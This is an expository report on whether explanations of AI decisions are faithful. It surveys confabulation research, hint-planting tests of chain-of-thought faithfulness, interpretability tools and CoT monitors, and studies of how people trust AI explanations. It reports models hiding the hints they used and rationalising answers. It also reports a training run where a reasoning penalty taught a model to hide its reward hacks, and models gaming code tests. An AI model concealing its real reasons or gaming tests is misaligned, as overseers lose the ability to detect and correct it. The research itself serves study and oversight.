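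Researchers can also work in the other direction, by proposing an algorithm and testing whether the network follows it. They need a map that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's steps. They then change the activity and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a 100% match between an algorithm for the task with Mary and John and language models with random weights. Those models had never learned anything, so the match came from the map.

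Restricting the map to simple, linear translations avoids this result but assumes that the network stores information in a form such a map can recover. So an explanation should admit the explainer's limits as well as the agent's. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions, including the assumption that a circuit contains every relevant causal path.

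Such experiments can support the claim that a circuit reproduces the behaviour under particular settings, but usually not the claim that it is the mechanism. This uncertainty doesn't affect every explanation. For example, a tester can confirm that the car switches to route A when the chance of a jam passes 14%, even without knowing which of many possible circuits makes it switch.

### When a false simplification helps

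Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do, and it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that research on explaining AI should relax the demand for truth and focus on whether people understand the model. The philosopher Will Fleisher similarly argues in his 2022 talk *Idealization and Explainable AI* that simplified models can give people real understanding of a complicated one "when things go well".

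Sullivan asks how to tell when they do. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, that model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

On the theory that Sullivan applies, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law by adding the interactions between particles back in as a series of corrections. The corrections are tiny at low pressure and high temperature, but they aren't at high pressure, so physicists use a different law there.

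The same check works for the car. Suppose clear trips on B take between 19 and 21 minutes. Calling them all 20 minutes is false, but including the variation doesn't change the average or the choice of route. Leaving out the jams would change both, because B would then average 20 minutes and look better than C.

Whether a simplification is harmless also depends on the question. The operator can leave out route C when explaining why the car preferred B to A, because C had no effect on that comparison, but needs to include C to support the claim that B is the best route available.

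An explanation method can pass this test in one case and fail it in another. In a well-known example, LIME's developers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them. LIME's simplified model highlighted the snow. This correctly identified what made the difference, though it was not a complete account of the classifier. Sullivan, however, concludes that the leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods are prone to failed idealisation, and suggests ways to improve them.

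Some philosophers object that people learn only from the true parts of an idealisation, and that the false parts are merely convenient. If they are right, explanations can still be simplified, but explainers have a reason to say which parts are simplified. Students learn roughly when real gases depart from the ideal gas law, but people who receive an explanation of a loan refusal rarely learn where it stops being accurate.

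### How well do people know their own reasons?

People may not be able to give a full and accurate account of their reasons either. Yampolskiy notes that most people can't explain how they recognise faces, and that people sometimes make up reasons for their actions afterwards. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a false account that the speaker sincerely believes, which in this report's terms is honest but not faithful.

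The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

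In another study, students memorised pairs of words before naming products. Some had learned "ocean–moon", which the researchers expected to bring the detergent Tide to mind. Pairs like this raised the rate at which students named the target product from 10% to 20%. Most students could still remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

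Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about why people do things, much as an outsider would, rather than observing those causes. In support, they reported that people who had only read about the experiments suggested much the same reasons as those who had taken part.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when counting those who later said they had suspected something. Some gave reasons that could apply only to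 the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with more serious choices. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) gave 162 Swedish voters a political survey, secretly changed some of their answers, and asked them to explain their positions. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and many argued for views opposite to those they had just expressed.

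Critics dispute how much these experiments show. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants had no chance to notice the effect, because it appeared only when groups were compared and each participant experienced only one condition. A student who names Tide can't know whether she would have named it without the word pair.

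Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned the stocking study. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair they saw, position affected the choice only indirectly. A shopper who said "This pair seemed a little better than the last" could then be reporting the comparison faithfully, even though the order of the pairs explains its result.

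Choice blindness shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but this doesn't prove that they are wrong about their reasons for choices they did make. The effect may also depend on how the experimenter questions them. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants detected the swap 80% of the time, though the interview might also have helped them remember the face.

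Johansson and colleagues found that people's explanations were about equally detailed, emotional and confident whether or not the photographs had been swapped, so a listener couldn't have used these qualities to tell which choices were real. Reports people make while still thinking tend to be more reliable than later ones, as Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), though only for thoughts the person is attending to at the time. Developers can apply this lesson more thoroughly to machines. If the car logs each route while examining it, nobody has to reconstruct later whether it considered route C.

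## Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can write its own explanations, unlike the car's route planner, whose explanations someone else has to write. Reasoning models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out that this text helps the models with harder problems and gives safety researchers something to check.

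Language models learn from human writing, which contains reasons for almost everything. A model could reach an answer in one way and justify it in another, and the justification would still read well.

### Planting a reason

Researchers can test whether a model gives its real reasons by planting a reason. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint that points to C. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses hints such as "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by an answer. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

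Early language models hardly ever mentioned the cues in a prompt that influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and others reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. When Anthropic gave reasoning models the answer outright in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

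In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Some later models do better. Jia and colleagues tested two open-weight models on difficult science questions and counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's study of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the models' training than on their size.

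These rates also depend on what counts as an admission. "The professor guessed C, but let me check" mentions the hint but doesn't admit relying on it. Jia and colleagues had four other language models judge whether the chain of thought explicitly acknowledged that the hint influenced the answer. Counting any mention of the hint would give a higher figure, so results from different studies aren't directly comparable.

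A model can also switch answers by chance. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that many faithfulness tests treat a single run as conclusive, although a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model chooses C 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, a quarter of its C answers with the hint might have occurred anyway, and it would be wrong to expect the model to cite the hint as a reason for those. Researchers can estimate this share by asking each question several times.

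Hint tests may not work for much longer, because the strongest models increasingly ignore planted hints, leaving no influence for their explanations to mention or omit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores planted hints may still leave out its real reasons for other decisions, such as refusing a loan.

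### Do explanations help people predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require tricking the model. If a model diagnosed heart disease largely because of a patient's age, and its explanation gives this reason, readers should be better at predicting the model's diagnosis of a similar patient of a different age. Researchers call this property simulatability.

Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. These cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. A model chose between two answers to each case and explained its choice. The researchers then took a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in no more than two features, and asked five other models to predict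 the first model's answer. Each predictor made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them. The explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. An increase from 90% to 93% would give the same score, because it removes 3 of the 10 points of error. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

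Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The subject mattered more, with NSG averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

No explanation could have earned a perfect score, because the models sometimes answer the same question inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by imagining a predictor that always predicts a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would score 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

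### Explanations that mislead every predictor

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones.

One of these cases was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Choosing to continue and then to swerve fits a rule of sparing the women, but anyone who relied on the stated principle would have expected the car to continue both times.

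Overall, Mayne and colleagues found little evidence that models mislead people mainly about their biases, as this example might suggest. When they asked models to predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. They conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the information most relevant to the task. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead in these tests. A bank's model might have one, and Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown whether results from harmless settings apply to such cases.

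### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This second model had access to the case and the answer, but not to how the first model had reached it.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
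|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from models reading their own chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't write one and still had an advantage.

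However, the advantage is small. The outsiders' explanations were about 90% as useful as the models' own, so any competent observer who knew the case and the answer could have provided most of what the predictors gained.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models know how they reach their decisions. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about that process, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The comparison with outside explanations is evidence against the claim that models have no such knowledge, but any particular explanation is still open to considerable doubt.

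### A useful explanation can still be false

An explanation may help people predict what a model does without describing how the model does it. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model combined calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

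Someone who believed this would predict the model's answer correctly, because both methods give 95. But an engineer trying to find out why the model got another sum wrong might waste days looking for a mistake in the carrying.

Barez and colleagues therefore set stricter conditions for a faithful chain of thought. They illustrate some of these conditions with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model calculates that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

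- Each step must be causally relevant. If replacing a step with its opposite doesn't change the answer, the step did no work.
- The answer must causally depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt includes the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, and the model copies this without mentioning where it came from. The steps before it were then not the real basis for the answer.
- The reasoning must be complete, which means including every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
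- The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't fit well with the others. If a model works out the third side incorrectly, uses the wrong figure and reports all of this, its account is faithful even though its mathematics is wrong. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly and say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, but they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. It seems better to drop soundness when judging faithfulness alone.

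Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them. A model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 cm in the next step and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have used a calculation it didn't write down.

Despite such cases, many researchers treat the chain of thought as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the subject and found that 217 relied on this assumption for their method or their claims about safety. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

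This criticism is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results. An explanation that removes a third of prediction errors is useful, and Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. But hospital staff who want to know whether a model ignored a patient's scan need more than explanations that modestly improve predictions on average.

### When does the written reasoning determine the answer?

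If a model would have given the same answer whatever its chain of thought contained, the chain can't explain that answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors. When a model had answered a question correctly, they changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

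With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the results depended heavily on the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors also differed, with altered numbers or operations in the mathematics questions and misleading statements in the others. To separate the effects of difficulty and kind of error, Jia and Mu put misleading statements in the school mathematics questions and altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task. The misleading statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time and the altered numbers 64.5% of the time, so difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

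Jia and Mu see a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. The text reveals little on easy tasks because the model doesn't use it, but the model does use it on hard tasks, so an error may spread before anyone can intervene.

The first half of this is open to question. A student who finds a 7 in her notes where the problem has a 2 will probably use the 2, but this doesn't mean she never uses her notes. Jia and Mu tried to sort the model's recoveries from errors into those where it corrected the error and those where it simply ignored it, but the results depended on the instructions they gave the language model that did the sorting. With one set of instructions, 4.0% of recoveries counted as ignoring the error, and with another, 89.2%. The finding that harder tasks produce more wrong answers doesn't depend on this distinction.

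Du, Hoyle and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), without planting any errors. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it continue 50 times from there and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step mattered if it substantially changed this proportion. On harder sets of mathematics problems, more responses contained at least one such step.

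The important steps are hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching the answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps in the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but still missed much of what the repeated runs showed.

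Du and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B was likely to get the right answer from the first step in 61% of responses when it used its thinking mode, compared with 24% when it didn't. They take this to mean that thinking helps mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 continuations includes new reasoning, and the model may still need that reasoning to reach the answer, just as a person who always gets long division right on paper may still need the paper.

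Evidence from inside the models is more direct. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's internal activity from before it had written any reasoning. The probes were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought at predicting whether the model would use a planted hint. At least for hints, some of what decides the answer can be detected before the reasoning begins.

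Jia, Benton and Easley combine several of these ideas in a definition. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. They require the chain to be

- sufficient, meaning that someone who knows C has little uncertainty about A, or H(A | C) is low;
- complete, meaning that P adds almost no information about A once C is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0;
- necessary, meaning that changing C changes A.

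A chain of thought is incomplete if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A proof that the model wrote after settling on its answer could be sufficient and complete but not necessary. Measuring these properties is harder than defining them. When the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with the less forthcoming DeepSeek model, one of their measures of necessity ranked the two in the wrong order. Several other measures ranked them correctly, but with only two models, a measure has an even chance of doing that by luck.

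### Tests where researchers know the answer

A language model's explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the full reason for most of its decisions. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to decide for reasons they have chosen. Plunkett and others (2025, cited by Mayne and colleagues) trained models to choose between options such as flats, using random weights for features like natural light and quiet. They then asked the models how much each feature counted.

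The weights were random, so a model couldn't work them out from general beliefs about what people want in a flat. The models' reports still reflected the weights they had learned, and further training in describing their decisions made the reports more accurate. This is good evidence that a model can know something about how it decides, although it can report a weight correctly without knowing how the network applies it. As with the models that described their trained attitudes to risk, a correct report may also come from something simpler than introspection.

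In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A correct answer had to name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, succeeded about 20% of the time. So models can sometimes report on their internal states, but they usually failed even in a test designed to reveal this ability. Noticing a concept is also much easier than explaining what it contributed to a decision.

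### Translating internal activity into text

Another system may be able to describe a model's internal activity when the model can't be relied on to do so. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated a model's activity at each stage of its reasoning into associated words, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, averaged about 0.74 over five datasets and two models. For one of those models, Qwen3, a language model that read only the text averaged 0.58. Internal activity therefore contains useful evidence, but a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't settle a dispute over one decision.

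Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further and describe a model's activity in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the system as two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, takes a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one layer and describes it in four or five short fragments of text. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from this description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is accurate.

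The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

For three Claude models it was about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the descriptions in fluent English, Anthropic first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

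Šekrst and Geld object that a description may be enough to identify an internal state without correctly explaining what the state does. Suppose a route-planning model has an internal state that raises its estimate of the chance of a jam and occurs only on rainy mornings. The description "rain" could be enough for the reconstructor to recover the numbers, but it wouldn't show that the state is about traffic. A false description could work just as well if the reconstructor had learned which state it goes with.

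Anthropic's researchers did check some descriptions in other ways. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activity at the end of the first line included a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Other descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

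These are real successes, and the couplet experiment is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that the state affects the output, but not that they show what kind of state it is. In one test, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers lost the model points instead of earning them, and the model's answers changed accordingly. Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. But the edit might equally have worked like a new instruction, which would change the answers whatever the model had believed before.

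Anthropic seems to share some of this caution. Its researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than individual claims, and look for confirmation from other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that turning internal activity into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools in production, but that the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A description of a model's "thoughts" is therefore a lead to investigate and doesn't settle why the model made a decision.

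### When training punishes an admission

Developers can accidentally make a model's stated reasons less faithful. During training, a model may learn to earn rewards with a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is known as reward hacking. If the training system penalises the model for discussing the shortcut in its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

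Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example of the second outcome. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Theproportion of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

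The 61% figure measures vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model admitted to 61% fewer hacks. At the start, the model admitted to 89 of every 100 hacks and didn't mention the other 11. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 by the end, 80 admitted and 46 unmentioned. Counting only the admitted hacks would show a slight improvement, even though the number of unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

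In a comparable run without this access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the change was probably caused by the penalty rather than by longer training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same concern applies to a company that trains its model to give reasons that customers, lawyers or regulators will accept. Penalising explanations that mention a forbidden factor could teach the model to leave the factor out of its explanations while still using it in its decisions. To rule this out, the company would have to test whether the factor still affects the decisions.

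Training can also make shortcuts easier to see. Jia, Benton and Easley kept the rewards the same but changed how the model learned from them. One method prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during training updates, so the model learns to rely more on its chain of thought. They tested this and similar methods on a task where models fixed faulty code. A model could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results while its reasoning described a genuine search for the bug. After training with these methods, the models' reasoning revealed more of the cheating.

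The models in these experiments had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A model that describes its shortcut in its reasoning is still taking it, but someone who reads that reasoning has a chance to notice the shortcut and reject the code.

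## How do people respond to honest and misleading explanations?

People usually can't check whether an explanation is faithful, so they have to judge it by how it sounds. Earlier sections covered whether explanations help people predict an agent. This section covers experiments on how explanations affect people's beliefs and decisions, including when the explanation or the AI is wrong.

### False explanations can persuade more than true ones

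In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only the label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model, had written the explanations by completing the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because", so each headline had one honest and one deceptive explanation.

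The researchers report that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs further in the wrong direction, by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones.

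The researchers did not include that last comparison in their preregistered analysis. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which left honest explanations less room to change them. The group's MIT Media Lab project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title describes deceptive AI systems that give explanations as "just as convincing as honest" ones. So there is stronger evidence that deceptive explanations persuade people than that they do so more effectively than honest ones.

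People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

All these explanations were about the news rather than the AI's own decisions. People may find it harder to resist a false reason for a loan refusal, because they can check a headline but can't inspect a bank's model.

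### When is trust appropriate?

It isn't necessarily bad for an explanation to increase trust, since people can also trust a good system too little. Trust is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system really is. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, made this definition precise for tasks in which a person either relies on an AI agent or relies on their own judgement:

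| Who is really better | Who the person thinks is better | Who the person relies on | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Agent | Appropriate trust |
| Person | Person | Person | Appropriate trust |
| Person | Agent | Agent | Over-trust |
| Agent | Person | Person | Under-trust |

People are inconsistent if they rely on whichever they think is worse, themselves or the agent. The outcome is still good if the one they choose does at least as well as the other. If both do equally well, trust is appropriate as long as the person's choice matches their belief about which is better.

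Researchers at Delft University of Technology had 160 people estimate the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. An AI agent gave the right answer for 11 of them. It gave a quarter of the participants only its data source, its estimate and its answer. It also told the others that it valued honesty, transparency or fairness, and then stressed how confident it was (honesty), how it had reached its answer (transparency) or possible bias in its data (fairness). In one fairness explanation, the agent warned that only Western annotators, none of them listed as chefs, had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

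| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 7.8% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 6.8% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 6.0% |

Only the fairness explanations significantly increased appropriate trust, but they hardly improved people's choices. People relied on the worse performer in 25.1% of rounds with the basic explanation and 23.6% with the fairness one (the sum of over-trust, under-trust and inconsistency with a bad outcome). The main change was that people's choices matched their stated beliefs more often.

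The measure also depends on hindsight, because it compares the two guesses in each round. Someone who sensibly relies on a usually accurate agent counts as over-trusting it in any round where its guess happens to be worse. By this standard, a passenger who knew all the risks of route B would have misplaced her trust whenever there was a jam.

People also rated their trust in the agent from 0 to 100, and trust was highest with the honesty explanations. One participant remarked that the agent mostly talked about being honest, and added, "I think it is, so I trust it". In the researchers' statistical model, these explanations raised trust by about 3 points in rounds where the agent was right and about 8 points where it was wrong. The agent was equally accurate in every version, so telling people that it valued honesty increased their trust without making it more appropriate.

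### Do people read the explanations?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, using data such as grades and unpaid fees. After each of 15 predictions, people saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. One group got no explanation. The others saw which facts had mattered most to the AI, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or a text.

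In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown it didn't follow it. However, this was the easiest case, and all of them had already answered correctly and learned that the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them.

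When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The odds of switching were 6.5 times higher with a text explanation than with none, and 4.9 times higher with a bar chart. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations led to a switch in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Among people who had used AI before, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

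The AI's help raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI itself was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people would have done about as well by always following it. A person who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, but here that achieved very little overall.

Spillner and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis, prompted by how little people had read. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round with a different AI, so the format may not account for all of the difference in persuasion.

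### How much could an explanation help?

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the people may have ignored it, or there may have been nothing to gain. To tell these apart, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, first calculate how much the explanation could have helped someone who made perfect use of the available information.

Suppose that it rains on 20% of mornings, and that route B jams on half of the rainy mornings but never on dry ones. That still makes one jam in every ten trips. A passenger who ignores the weather should always take B, which averages 27 minutes. On rainy mornings, though, B averages 55 minutes and A takes 30. A passenger who uses the weather perfectly takes A when it rains and B when it doesn't, so her average is

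0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 minutes.

Guo and colleagues call this difference, 5 minutes a trip, the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by going from no information about the day to perfect use of the weather.

The next step is to see how much of this people already achieve. An explanation can add nothing if passengers always avoid B in the rain, but it could still save them all 5 minutes if they ignore the weather.

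Finally, an experiment measures what happens when people get the explanation. If the explanation persuades passengers who used to ignore the weather to take A on half of the rainy mornings, their average falls to 24.5 minutes. This saves them 2.5 minutes, half of what was possible.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who has all the facts of the case and the AI's prediction. A program computes the explanation from those same inputs, so the explanation can't contain more information about the right decision. Explanations can still help real people, who don't notice or use all the information they have.

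This method measures how useful an explanation is, not whether it is honest. If an operator lied that the police close route B whenever it rains, passengers would still take route A on the right mornings, so the explanation would score as well as a true one.

### Explanations that carry no information

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7.

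The random highlighting contained no information about the review or the AI's reasons, yet its effect was not clearly smaller than that of the real explanations. The 95% confidence intervals were 3 to 10 points for random highlighting and 7 to 13 for LIME. Perhaps any highlighting makes the AI look more competent, so people follow it more often. That would help them when the AI is better at the task than they are and harm them when it is worse.

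In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation raised or lowered their accuracy by more than about 2 points. The calculation could have predicted this, because the explanations contained little that people had missed when judging unaided.

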